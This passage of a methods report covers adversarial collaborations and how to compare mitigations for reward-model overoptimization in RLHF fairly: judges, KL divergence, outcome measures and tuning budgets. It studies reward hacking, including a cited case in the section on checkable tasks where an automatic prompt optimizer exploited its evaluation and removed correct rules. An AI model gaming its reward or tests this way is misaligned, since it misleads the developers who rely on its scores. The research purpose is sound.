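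They found that happiness levelled off as income rose among the least happy 15 to 20%. At the 15th percentile of happiness, doubling a household income below $100,000 was associated with a gain of about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Above $100,000, the gain was only about 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. At the 35th percentile, the gain was between 0.8 and 0.9 points in both income ranges. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

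The result also explained why the original papers disagreed. High earners had answered most of the 2010 questions as positively as they could, so the survey could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. It mainly measured unhappiness, which does stop falling at higher incomes. Killingsworth had looked only at average happiness, which hid this leveling off among the least happy people.

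However, agreement between former opponents doesn't guarantee that their analysis is right. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the former opponents took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation, rather than estimating it from the new data. Their method also let happiness jump suddenly at the threshold, which doesn't fit their explanation. A critic from neither side might have caught this before publication. Deaton did not take part, and their joint paper warns readers not to assume he agrees with it.

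### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent case is Cogitate, a large project testing two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the relevant network probably lies mainly at the back of the cortex. In global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role. According to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), researchers had mostly tested these theories separately.

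*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports results from 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

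Supporters of the theories helped design the study and registered their predictions, along with the results that would count as passing or failing. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. For the two types of scan, they used a third of the data to refine the analysis, registered the refined version, and applied it to the other two-thirds.

One test concerned brain activity while a picture stays on the screen. IIT predicts that activity at the back of the cortex continues for as long as the person sees the picture. GNWT predicts a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears, with little activity in between. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 followed the duration of the picture, and IIT passed this test under the registered criteria. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the picture appeared, but none showed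 the predicted pair of bursts.

IIT did worse on a test of connections between brain areas. It predicts that certain areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronized throughout the experience, and the researchers did not find this. GNWT predicts a brief connection with the prefrontal cortex, which was also missing on the registered measure but appeared on a second, exploratory one. Without a registered plan, a supporter of GNWT could easily have presented the second measure as the main one. The test was also uneven, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas that matter for IIT's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

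Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenged central claims of both theories and declined to name a winner. The neutral researchers gave their assessment first, and supporters of each theory then gave theirs. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) also reported no winner when the project presented its early results that year.

Other researchers still tried to judge which theory did better. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* concludes from the early results that IIT did not win but that its rival did worse. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says the results counted against the central predictions of both theories, and adds that supporters of GNWT have published their own interpretation of the data.

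The registered criteria could not settle this argument, because they applied to one prediction at a time, and the three ways of measuring brain activity sometimes gave different results. The project ranked the predictions by importance but had no formula for combining them into an overall score, and Ferrante and colleagues call for one. The tests also covered where and when brain activity occurs, rather than the mathematical core of either theory, so a supporter could give up a claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the rest of the theory.

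For such reasons, *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* rejects the idea that these collaborations fit a view of science in which decisive experiments eliminate theories. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

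### Do the participants change their minds?

Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. Five people complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

The participants still thought the work was worthwhile. Most rated it higher in quality than their other research, none rated it lower, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. Their collaborations were probably among the more successful ones, though. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had started a collaboration without finishing it replied. The answers also rely on memory, because the survey did not record what participants believed beforehand.

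Views about the future of AI can be just as hard to shift. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published an exercise in which people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it discussed their reasons at length, but their forecasts of catastrophe changed little.

Kahneman said in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, that "people don't change their minds." Even if that is true of the participants, a collaboration can be useful because researchers who have not taken a side can compare the result with both sets of predictions and update their own views.

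### Stating predictions as probabilities

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose a way to make that comparison more precise. They treat each study as a source of evidence that may be informative without being decisive, and they score the rival theories on a common scale. In a simple version, each side states how probable each possible result is if its own claim is true. Observers then update their beliefs with Bayes' rule:

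new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under claim A ÷ probability of the result under claim B).

Suppose two groups of researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty has any benefit beyond that of early stopping. They agree to compare penalized and unpenalized policies at equal KL divergence and to test whether the penalty raises the gold reward by more than a set margin. The group that thinks the penalty has no further benefit puts the chance of such an increase at 10%, and the other group puts it at 70%.

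Before the experiment starts, one observer, Ana, is 80% confident in the early-stopping claim, and another, Ben, is 20% confident. If the penalty shows no lead, the odds in favour of the claim triple, since 90 ÷ 30 = 3. Ana's odds go from 4:1 to 12:1, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 3:4. If the penalty does lead, each observer's odds fall to a seventh of their starting value.

| Confidence in the early-stopping claim | Before the experiment | If the penalty shows no lead | If the penalty leads |
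|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 92% | 36% |
| Ben | 20% | 43% | 3% |

One result should move both observers in the same direction, but it doesn't bring them into agreement. After three independent results with no lead, Ana would be at 99% and Ben at 87%. Three runs with the same reward model might not be independent, because they could all share a peculiarity of that model, and multiplying the odds three times would then overstate the evidence.

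Cautious predictions weaken a test. If the two sides had given "no lead" a 60% and a 50% chance, that result would move Ben only from 20% to 23%. Each side may be tempted to hedge like this to protect itself from embarrassment. Before spending any compute, they can check whether their predictions are too cautious by calculating how far each possible result would move someone like Ben.

INTREPID, another collaboration on consciousness, illustrates the problem. In one of its experiments, a picture fades from a person's awareness while it is still on the screen. The person then either looks toward it or keeps still while the display moves to recreate the same view. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) lists what three theories predict. The theory under test holds that what people see changes only when the brain actively samples its surroundings.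 It predicts with high confidence that the picture will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The other two predict that it will reappear sooner or that there will be no difference, one with medium confidence and the other with low.

The protocol gives these confidences in words. If they mean a 95% chance of a faster return under the first theory and 50% under a rival, a faster return would multiply the odds for the first theory by only 1.9, while finding no difference would divide them by 10. The experiment could therefore weaken that theory much more than it could strengthen it.

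INTREPID addresses this by running several experiments, each built mainly around one theory, and judging them together. But its protocols differ in how firmly they commit to using the Bayesian method to analyse the combined results. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* says that the researchers will use it, while Robinson and colleagues say only that they may. If the combined analysis is supposed to decide between the theories, the researchers should fix it in advance, like any other primary analysis.

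### Which claims about training methods qualify?

The developers of a mitigation have a theory about why it works, but they also want people to use their method, and they can change it if it does worse than a rival method. If the bounded reward of Fu and colleagues did worse than an ensemble, they could choose another bounded function and publish a new version. The collaboration would have tested the first version but would provide little evidence about the second.

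Many claims about mitigations also don't conflict. Two teams can both be right that their methods reduce overoptimization. The claims about inoculation prompting discussed earlier are compatible too, because the researchers measured different outcomes. An adversarial collaboration would have nothing to test until two sides made opposing predictions about the same outcome.

The ensemble dispute comes closer. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, so the two teams might make different predictions about a cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty and human labels. They would have to choose a judge they both trusted.

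The KL-penalty claim is an even clearer test case, because an opponent would have to predict that penalized policies earn more gold reward at the same KL divergence. Both sides would need to agree on how to estimate the divergence and how small a difference to treat as zero. Gao and colleagues suspected that their result depended on hyperparameters, so they might change their minds if penalized policies earned more gold reward under several reasonable settings.

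That opponent may be hard to find. The favourable results for the penalty discussed earlier also fit the early-stopping account. If both sides wrote down exactly what they believed, they might find they agreed, as some of the neuroscience teams did.

Researchers could still disagree about whether developers should use a penalty or stop training early, since developers usually have to choose the penalty strength or stopping point without a gold reward to guide them. To compare the two approaches, researchers could choose a penalty coefficient and a stopping rule on one dataset, then apply each unchanged to a new dataset and reward model. A supporter of the penalty might predict that it will do better because it restrains the policy throughout training, while a sceptic might predict that it will do worse because the right coefficient depends on the scale of the new reward model's scores.

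### Objections and replies

**Time and money.** *Methodological issues in consciousness research* criticizes collaborations on consciousness for taking years and a great deal of money while each covers only a few of more than two dozen theories. INTREPID began with workshops in 2020, and Robinson and colleagues were still collecting data when they published their protocol in December 2025. AI models would change several times in that time.

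Small training experiments can be much faster, like the two-hour runs by Li and colleagues. Negotiation would probably take longer than the training, and the eight mitigations introduced at the start form 28 pairs. So it makes more sense to reserve adversarial collaborations for a few claims that affect many other comparisons. Isch and colleagues also recommend them for selected disputes.

**Compromise designs.** Two sides may agree on a test only because it threatens neither side's position. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may test something peripheral to all of them. In the ensemble dispute, one side might want labels from a gold model and the other might want labels from people. If the experiment mixed the two, each side could blame an unwelcome result on the labels it disliked. It would be better, though more expensive, to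 run the experiment once with each kind of label and make separate predictions for each.

**Losers who reinterpret the result.** A side that loses can question the measurement or revise its theory, and sometimes it will be right. The joint study of goal setting succeeded because the researchers took seriously the possibility that a small difference in procedure had caused the conflict. But a loser can always find some such difference afterwards. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who favour a theory but have staked less of their reputation on it than its main proponents. They also recommend that participants write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. Written predictions can't make anyone concede, but they let readers see when an explanation is new. Readers of the Cogitate paper can check, for example, that supporters of GNWT predicted a second burst of activity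 before anyone knew it was missing.

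## Choosing the outcome measure in advance

Rival researchers who agree on the models, data and training code could still disagree about which method won, because the same training runs can favour different methods under different measures. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model judge that scored each answer against a list of criteria. Their mitigation hides a random part of the list at each step, so the model can't rely on satisfying any one criterion. A stronger judge that wasn't used in training supplied the gold reward. On science questions, their largest model reached a best gold score of 67.5% with ordinary training and 69.8% with half the criteria hidden, a gain of 2.3 points. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the scores were 50.4% and 57.4%, a gain of 7 points.

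### Who or what judges the answers

**A larger reward model** can score millions of answers cheaply and consistently. Coste and colleagues explain that experimenters usually make this "gold" model much larger than the proxy used in training, to imitate real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But the gold model can still share the proxy's errors. Suppose training makes answers 200 words longer and people would rate them 0.3 points lower, but both reward models add 0.5 points for length. The gold score then rises by 0.2 points although the answers are worse, and a mitigation that keeps answers short appears to do harm. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their proxies from different model families, which should make shared errors less likely but can't rule them out.

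Changing the judge can change how methods rank. Nguyen and colleagues compared five versions of DPO on chat answers, using a trained reward model and GPT-4 as separate judges. A version that penalizes length came second under the reward model, with a win rate of 83.9%, and last under GPT-4, with 58.0%. The results varied by only about a point across three seeds, so the difference is probably not due to chance. GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers, or the penalty may have removed useful content. We can't tell which from the win rates alone.

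**Human judgement** is closer to what developers care about, but it takes many comparisons. Showing that one method wins 55% of comparisons rather than 50% takes about 780 independent comparisons (for 80% power at the 5% significance level), and showing that it wins 52% takes about 4,900. Researchers who rely on human judges can therefore test a few checkpoints but not a whole training curve. Sun and van der Schaar note that many evaluations correct for people's preference for long answers. Whether to make that correction depends partly on what the developer wants, so it should be specified in the plan.

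**Checkable tasks** include programs with unit tests and mathematics problems with known answers. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for reinforcement learning, a correct final answer earns 1 point and any other answer loses 1. The result of such a check does not depend on length or style. But the check covers only what someone thought to test, and the reference answers can be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which corrupted labels led an automatic prompt optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. Exploiting the evaluation also raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases from 68.1% to 100%.

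Recent measurements also show low agreement between judges. After 600 steps of ordinary training on medical questions, Yang and colleagues' training judge accepted, and their gold judge rejected, 41.5% of all criteria. The reverse happened for 2.5%, so the two judges agreed on 56%. When half the criteria were hidden during training, they agreed on 59%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 60 to 75% agreement between human annotators mentioned earlier, because annotators choose between two answers, while these judges accept or reject single criteria.

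Agreement also changes during training. In the ordinary medical run, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points, so an agreement rate measured on the starting model's answers would have overstated agreement later in training. Even a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a good result, since *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. The source of the reference labels matters too. Wahi points out that in one benchmark of 54 code directories, people labelled only 15, and a model calibrated on human labels labelled the rest.

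Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the gap between their judges, not its size, because a judge with a constant bias can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still mislead them.

### When to compare the methods

Researchers can compare methods after equal numbers of steps, at equal KL divergence, at equal compute, at each method's best checkpoint or at the last one. An invented example shows how much this matters. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows at a steady rate. Suppose that three runs follow the reinforcement learning curve from the start of the report:

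- The ordinary run has a = 1 and b = 0.5, and d grows by 1 every 200 steps.
- The half-speed run has the same a and b, but a lower learning rate, so d grows by 1 every 400 steps.
- The third run has a better reward model, which lowers b to 0.4, and moves at the ordinary speed.

The table gives the gold reward, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| Steps | Ordinary | Half speed | Better reward model |
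|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.31 (4 nats) | 1.00 (1 nat) | 1.45 (4 nats) |
| 800 | 1.23 (16 nats) | 1.31 (4 nats) | 1.78 (16 nats) |
| 1,200 | 0.62 (36 nats) | 1.35 (9 nats) | 1.70 (36 nats) |
| 1,600 | −0.32 (64 nats) | 1.23 (16 nats) | 1.35 (64 nats) |
| 2,000 | −1.51 (100 nats) | 0.98 (25 nats) | 0.79 (100 nats) |

At a divergence of 16 nats, the ordinary run and the half-speed run both have a gold reward of 1.23, which the ordinary run reaches after 800 steps and the half-speed run after 1,600. Their best checkpoints are also equal, at 1.36. But after 1,200 steps the half-speed run scores more than twice as much as the ordinary run, so researchers who compared them at that point might report that they had reduced overoptimization. The better reward model raises the gold reward at 16 nats from 1.23 to 1.78. Yet after 2,000 steps it scores less than the half-speed run, so researchers who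 compared the two then would choose the wrong method.

Slower training can still help a developer who has to guess when to stop. The half-speed run stays within 0.14 points of its peak from step 800 to step 1,600, which gives the developer a window of 800 steps instead of 400. But anyone can get this benefit by lowering the learning rate, so a new mitigation should have to do better than that.

The right point at which to compare methods depends on the decision the result will inform. Comparing them after equal numbers of training steps, or at the last checkpoint, suits a developer who will follow a fixed recipe. Comparing them at equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget, once both sides agree on what to count. Comparing best checkpoints assumes that the developer can recognize the best one. Comparing at equal KL divergence from the starting model tests whether a method improves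 the answers or just makes the policy move away from that model more slowly.

To address this problem, Yang and colleagues checked that their mitigation hardly changed the reward on the training task, and they extended some runs to two full passes through the data to see whether the decline was only delayed. They also compared runs at points where the training judge had wrongly accepted the same share of criteria, according to the gold judge. On science questions, the lead was 1.7 points at a matched share of 35%, compared with 7 points at equal steps. On medical questions, the lead grew from 2.0 to 2.8 points.

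### A model with five possible answers

Wahi built a model small enough to calculate exactly. A language model can give only five answers, and two different proxies score them.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

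Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e, while Proxy B overrates the most common answer, a. The starting model's average true reward is 0.31.

Three procedures then optimize each proxy. The first is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The second, reweighting, stands in for training the model's weights. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ × proxy score), with λ up to 20, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The third stands in for prompting and can only shift probability along one fixed direction, from a toward e or back, up to a set strength. Wahi reports most of the results for proxy A and the prompting result for proxy B. The remaining figures, including the KL divergences, come from the same formulas.

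| Procedure | True reward, proxy A, at 1.1 nats | Proxy A, largest budget | Proxy B, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 (5.3 nats) | 0.00 (0.7 nats) |
| Reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 (2.7 nats) | 0.09 (0.5 nats) |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 (1.2 nats) | 0.04 (0.4 nats) |

With proxy A, the order at 1.1 nats is the reverse of the order at the largest budgets. Prompting ranks first at the largest budget because its limit is 1.2 nats, while best-of-n continues until it almost always returns answer e. With proxy B, reweighting ranks first, but all three procedures do worse than leaving the model alone. The values and budget limits are invented, so this example can't show which procedure is safer in practice, but it does show that a ranking can depend on which errors the proxy makes and where the experimenter stops.

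### Does KL divergence measure harmful change?

The five-answer model also illustrates an objection to comparing methods at equal KL divergence. A change of 1.1 nats doubled the true reward with proxy A, whereas prompting with proxy B eliminated most of the true reward within 0.4 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same point about language models: changes unrelated to reward can increase a policy's KL divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

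A large divergence can also be harmless. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy that moved far from its starting model without a KL penalty and still performed well, because its reward model gave conservative scores. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point.

KL divergence does limit how much worse the proxy's errors can get. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error on any answer lies within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2). This bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, so it doesn't help at the divergences in most of the experiments described so far.

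*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the chi-squared divergence, one of several proposed alternatives to the KL divergence. This measure takes the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the starting model's answers. It rises sharply when a rare answer becomes common. Suppose one answer rises from 0.1% to 10% and all others shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. If the model instead drops half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is higher, at 0.69 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is only 1.

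Chi-squared divergence doesn't reliably identify harm either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties based on each divergence in four simple grid games, to see whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and one that exploited the proxy. In 9 of the 16 combinations of game, policy type and divergence, no strength worked for any of ten seeds.

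Other measures, such as the distance in Miao and colleagues' second penalty, use a model's internal representations. They chose Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how features vary together, because straight-line distance did not separate hacked answers from normal ones. Huang and colleagues could tell the two kinds of answer apart using a policy's hidden states, but illustrated this with only 16 examples. These measures may help find reward hacking, but they would be a poor basis for a comparison in which one side's own reward model supplies the distances.

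Proxy reward is another option, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when plotted against it than against KL divergence. But many mitigations change the proxy, so their scores have no common scale. KL divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities, which makes it the most practical choice for methods that use the same training algorithm. A plan that compares different algorithms should also report results at equal steps or equal compute.

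### Three candidate primary outcomes

Let G(k) be the gold gain at a divergence of k nats: the policy's average gold reward minus the starting model's, divided by the standard deviation of the gold reward across the starting model's answers. A registration could then name one of these as its primary outcome:

- **Gold reward at a fixed divergence:** G(k*), where k* is chosen in advance. Which method gives better answers after moving the same distance?
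- **Fall from the peak:** the highest value of G(k) between 0 and K, minus G(K). How much does a developer lose by training for too long?
- **Area under the gold curve:** (1/K) ∫ G(k) dk, from 0 to K. How good are the answers on average if the developer might stop anywhere up to K?

The invented runs give the following values with k* = 16 and K = 36, if we treat their gold rewards as already standardized. The last column is for a method that never changes answer quality.

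| Outcome | Ordinary | Better reward model | No change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at 16 nats | 1.23 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Fall from the peak | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 1.08 | 1.67 | 0 |

Fall from the peak should never be the only outcome measure, because a useless method has no gains to lose and so scores best. Noise also tends to inflate the measured fall, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. Gui and colleagues therefore count a fall only if its 95% interval, widened to allow for picking the peak from the same data, excludes zero. In one test, a reward model chose between answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 answers per prompt and was 6.0 points lower at 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). When a placeholder replaced the missing question, the fall was 0.8 points (interval −0.7 to 2.3), so they did not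 count it.

The area under the curve is less sensitive to a single noisy checkpoint, but it depends on which quantity is on the horizontal axis. The better reward model leads by 0.58 when averaged over KL divergence and by 0.39 when averaged over the square root of KL divergence.

Gold reward at a fixed divergence is the easiest measure to interpret, but the result depends on the divergence chosen, k*. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that a proxy with errors only among the best answers can look acceptable at a small divergence and fail badly at a larger one. Researchers testing protection against overoptimization should set k* beyond the point where the ordinary method's gold reward peaks. They can locate that peak in a pilot run of the ordinary method alone, before they have any results for the methods they will compare it with.

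Some measures track disagreement between the rewards instead. *Better Call Reward* (2026) defines a "regret gap" as the gain in proxy reward minus α times the gain in gold reward, with α fitted during the first tenth of training. If α is 2 and the proxy has gained 6 points while the gold reward has gained 1.5, the gap is 3, even though the answers have improved. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. These measures can help explain a result, but they don't directly measure which method gives better answers.

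### What two laboratories would have to fix

Two laboratories that register "gold reward at 16 nats" could still get different numbers from the same trained models. To prevent this, the plan needs to specify:

- **The judge.** This means the exact version of the gold model and its instructions, or the test code. For human judges, it means the instructions, the number of people per comparison and the rule for ties.
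- **The answers.** The plan should list the test prompts, the number of answers to each, the sampling temperature and the maximum length. It should also say how to score an answer that runs out of space. On science questions, every late answer from Yang and colleagues' ordinary run reached the limit.
- **The scale.** Both laboratories must subtract the same starting model's average and divide by the same standard deviation.
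- **The direction of the KL divergence.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that training algorithms use both directions. If a model moves from a 50–50 split between two answers to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 nats when averaged over the new model's answers and 0.51 over the old model's.
- **The unit and estimator.** A divergence of 4 nats for a 200-token answer is 0.02 nats per token. The plan also needs the formula and the number of sampled answers. For best-of-n, the usual formula gives an upper limit. In the five-answer model with n = 8 and proxy A, it gives 1.20 nats and the exact value is 1.11.
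- **The checkpoints.** If no checkpoint falls at exactly 16 nats, the laboratories need the same rule for interpolating between the nearest two.
- **Runs that never reach k*.** With weak regularization, Nguyen and colleagues' method stopped moving at about 30 nats, so it would have no score at 36. The plan could require a run with a weaker penalty or set k* lower, but leaving the method out would hide the problem.
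- **The averaging.** Each training run should give one number, averaged over prompts, before anyone averages across runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated a medical run with a smaller model and half the criteria hidden, its late gold score fell from 26.2% to 23.1%, about the same as the 23.2% from ordinary training.

The simplest safeguard is to register the scoring code along with the plan. Both laboratories can then run it on the same saved pilot answers and fix the cause of any difference in their scores before the main runs begin.

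## Fixing baselines, tuning effort and compute budgets

Even with identical scoring code, a comparison can produce a false winner if researchers tune one method more than the other. Every method has settings (hyperparameters), such as a learning rate or a penalty strength, and researchers usually try several values and report the best result. A method's tuning budget is the number of tries it gets, or the compute used for them.

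### How extra tuning creates a false winner

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, the method it has to beat, so that scores from both follow the same bell curve. A team runs the new method 20 times and the baseline twice, then compares the best run of each.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the mean, and let Φ(x) be the probability that one run scores below x. The best of n independent runs is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The slope of that function gives the probability density of the best score, n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the bell curve. The expected best score is therefore

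E(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

For n = 2 this equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. Larger values need a computer.

| Runs | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If two methods are equally good but the new one gets 20 runs and the baseline gets 2, the new method's best run has an expected lead of 1.87 − 0.56, or about 1.3 standard deviations. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the new method will appear to be 0.13 better. It will also win about 91% of such comparisons, because each of the 22 runs is equally likely to be the best, and 20 of them are the new method's. Small differences in the number of runs matter much less. Trying one method 25 times and the other 20 creates an expected lead of only 0.1 standard deviations.

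If the runs differ only by chance, the lead disappears when the team retrains both winners with new seeds. In practice, some settings are better than others. If settings and chance each account for half of the variance, retraining removes half of the lead and leaves about 0.65 standard deviations. The remaining difference between the trained models is real, but it comes from the extra search, and the baseline would have gained as much from 20 tries. A fair comparison therefore needs equal tuning and fresh runs of the chosen settings.

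### Performance at every budget

Researchers can also show how the result depends on the budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected score of the best model against the number of settings tried. The curve needs no extra training because it reuses scores from a random search the researchers have already run.

Suppose five random settings gave win rates of 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65%. Three of the five are at or below 63%, so the chance that the best of two draws with replacement is at or below 63% is (3/5)² = 0.36. The chance that it is at or below 62% is (2/5)² = 0.16, so the chance that it is exactly 63% is 0.20. Calculating this probability for each score and taking the weighted average gives an expected best of 63.8% for two tries.

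*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the calculation allows the same setting to be drawn twice. In the example, averaging over only the ten pairs of different settings gives 64.0%. The bias matters most near the end of the curve, where the number of tries approaches the number of scores available.

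In several of Dodge and colleagues' examples, the best method changed with the budget. They tried 50 settings each for a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network, both judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to about ten tries, and the network did better after that. They also compared three ways of representing words. Fixed word vectors did best with less than two hours of search, features from a pretrained model did best with between six hours and a day, and fine-tuning the pretrained model did best with ten days.

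A single number for each method doesn't show any of this, and readers often can't work out the budget. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried, and only 8% reported the range they had searched.

A comparison with unequal budgets can still be useful if the method with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving that method more tuning would not reverse the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

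### Weak baselines in earlier research

Researchers in several fields have found that supposed progress came mostly from tuning. In language modelling, Melis and colleagues (2018) gave the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, 1,500 rounds of automated tuning, and it outperformed newer designs. Lucic and colleagues (2018) retested image-generation methods that train two networks against each other. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none was consistently better than the original method. Musgrave and colleagues (2020) found only marginal improvement over several years of work on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together.

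Disputes about optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, have followed the same pattern. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) reviews several. In 2017, one group reported that models trained with the popular optimizer Adam did much worse on new data than those trained with an older method. That group had left two of Adam's settings at their defaults. When another group tuned all of them, Adam did as well as the older method or slightly better. Researchers also introduced the optimizers LARS and LAMB for training on very large batches of data, and a later team matched their results by carefully tuning standard optimizers.

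The choice of which hyperparameter values to search can bias a comparison even when both methods get the same number of tries. Dahl and colleagues tuned the AdamW optimizer over a narrow range and over a broader one that contained it. With 20 tries, the narrow range gave better results on all eight of their tasks. On one image-classification task, the error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. A researcher could report that 1.6-point gap as an improvement, even though both versions used the same algorithm.

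### Optimizers under equal tuning

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of this kind. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and the developers of many alternatives have claimed that theirs make training 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen and colleagues compared ten of these alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

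Several of the earlier papers had trained their AdamW baseline with a recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which could account for the whole of a claimed twofold speed-up.

Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimizer by the same procedure for six combinations of model size and amount of data. They changed one setting at a time, tried each value on a list, kept any value that clearly improved the result, and repeated the cycle until nothing helped. For larger runs, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale, or predicted those values from the smaller runs.

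To measure speed, they fitted a curve for how AdamW's error falls with more training data. If a rival reached some error after 10 billion tokens and the curve showed that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up was 1.3. No optimizer exceeded 1.4. The best ones, including Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast on small models and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the advantage no longer improved results on standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0% after the longest training.

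The practical gain may be even smaller than 1.1, because Wen and colleagues counted tokens rather than time, and the fastest optimizers do more computation at each step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to that limit would cancel most of the advantage.

Two teams can tune every method carefully and still disagree. Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimizers beat Muon. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues tested one of those two and found that Muon beat it. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the conflict. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Each team's choice suited its hardware. The teams could have agreed to test both batch sizes, although a registered plan would not have shown which was right.

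Developers have adopted Muon anyway. Wen and colleagues note that Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released a model trained with it. Adoption shows that these developers found Muon useful, but not how much it speeds up training.

### AlgoPerf, a competition with rules fixed in advance

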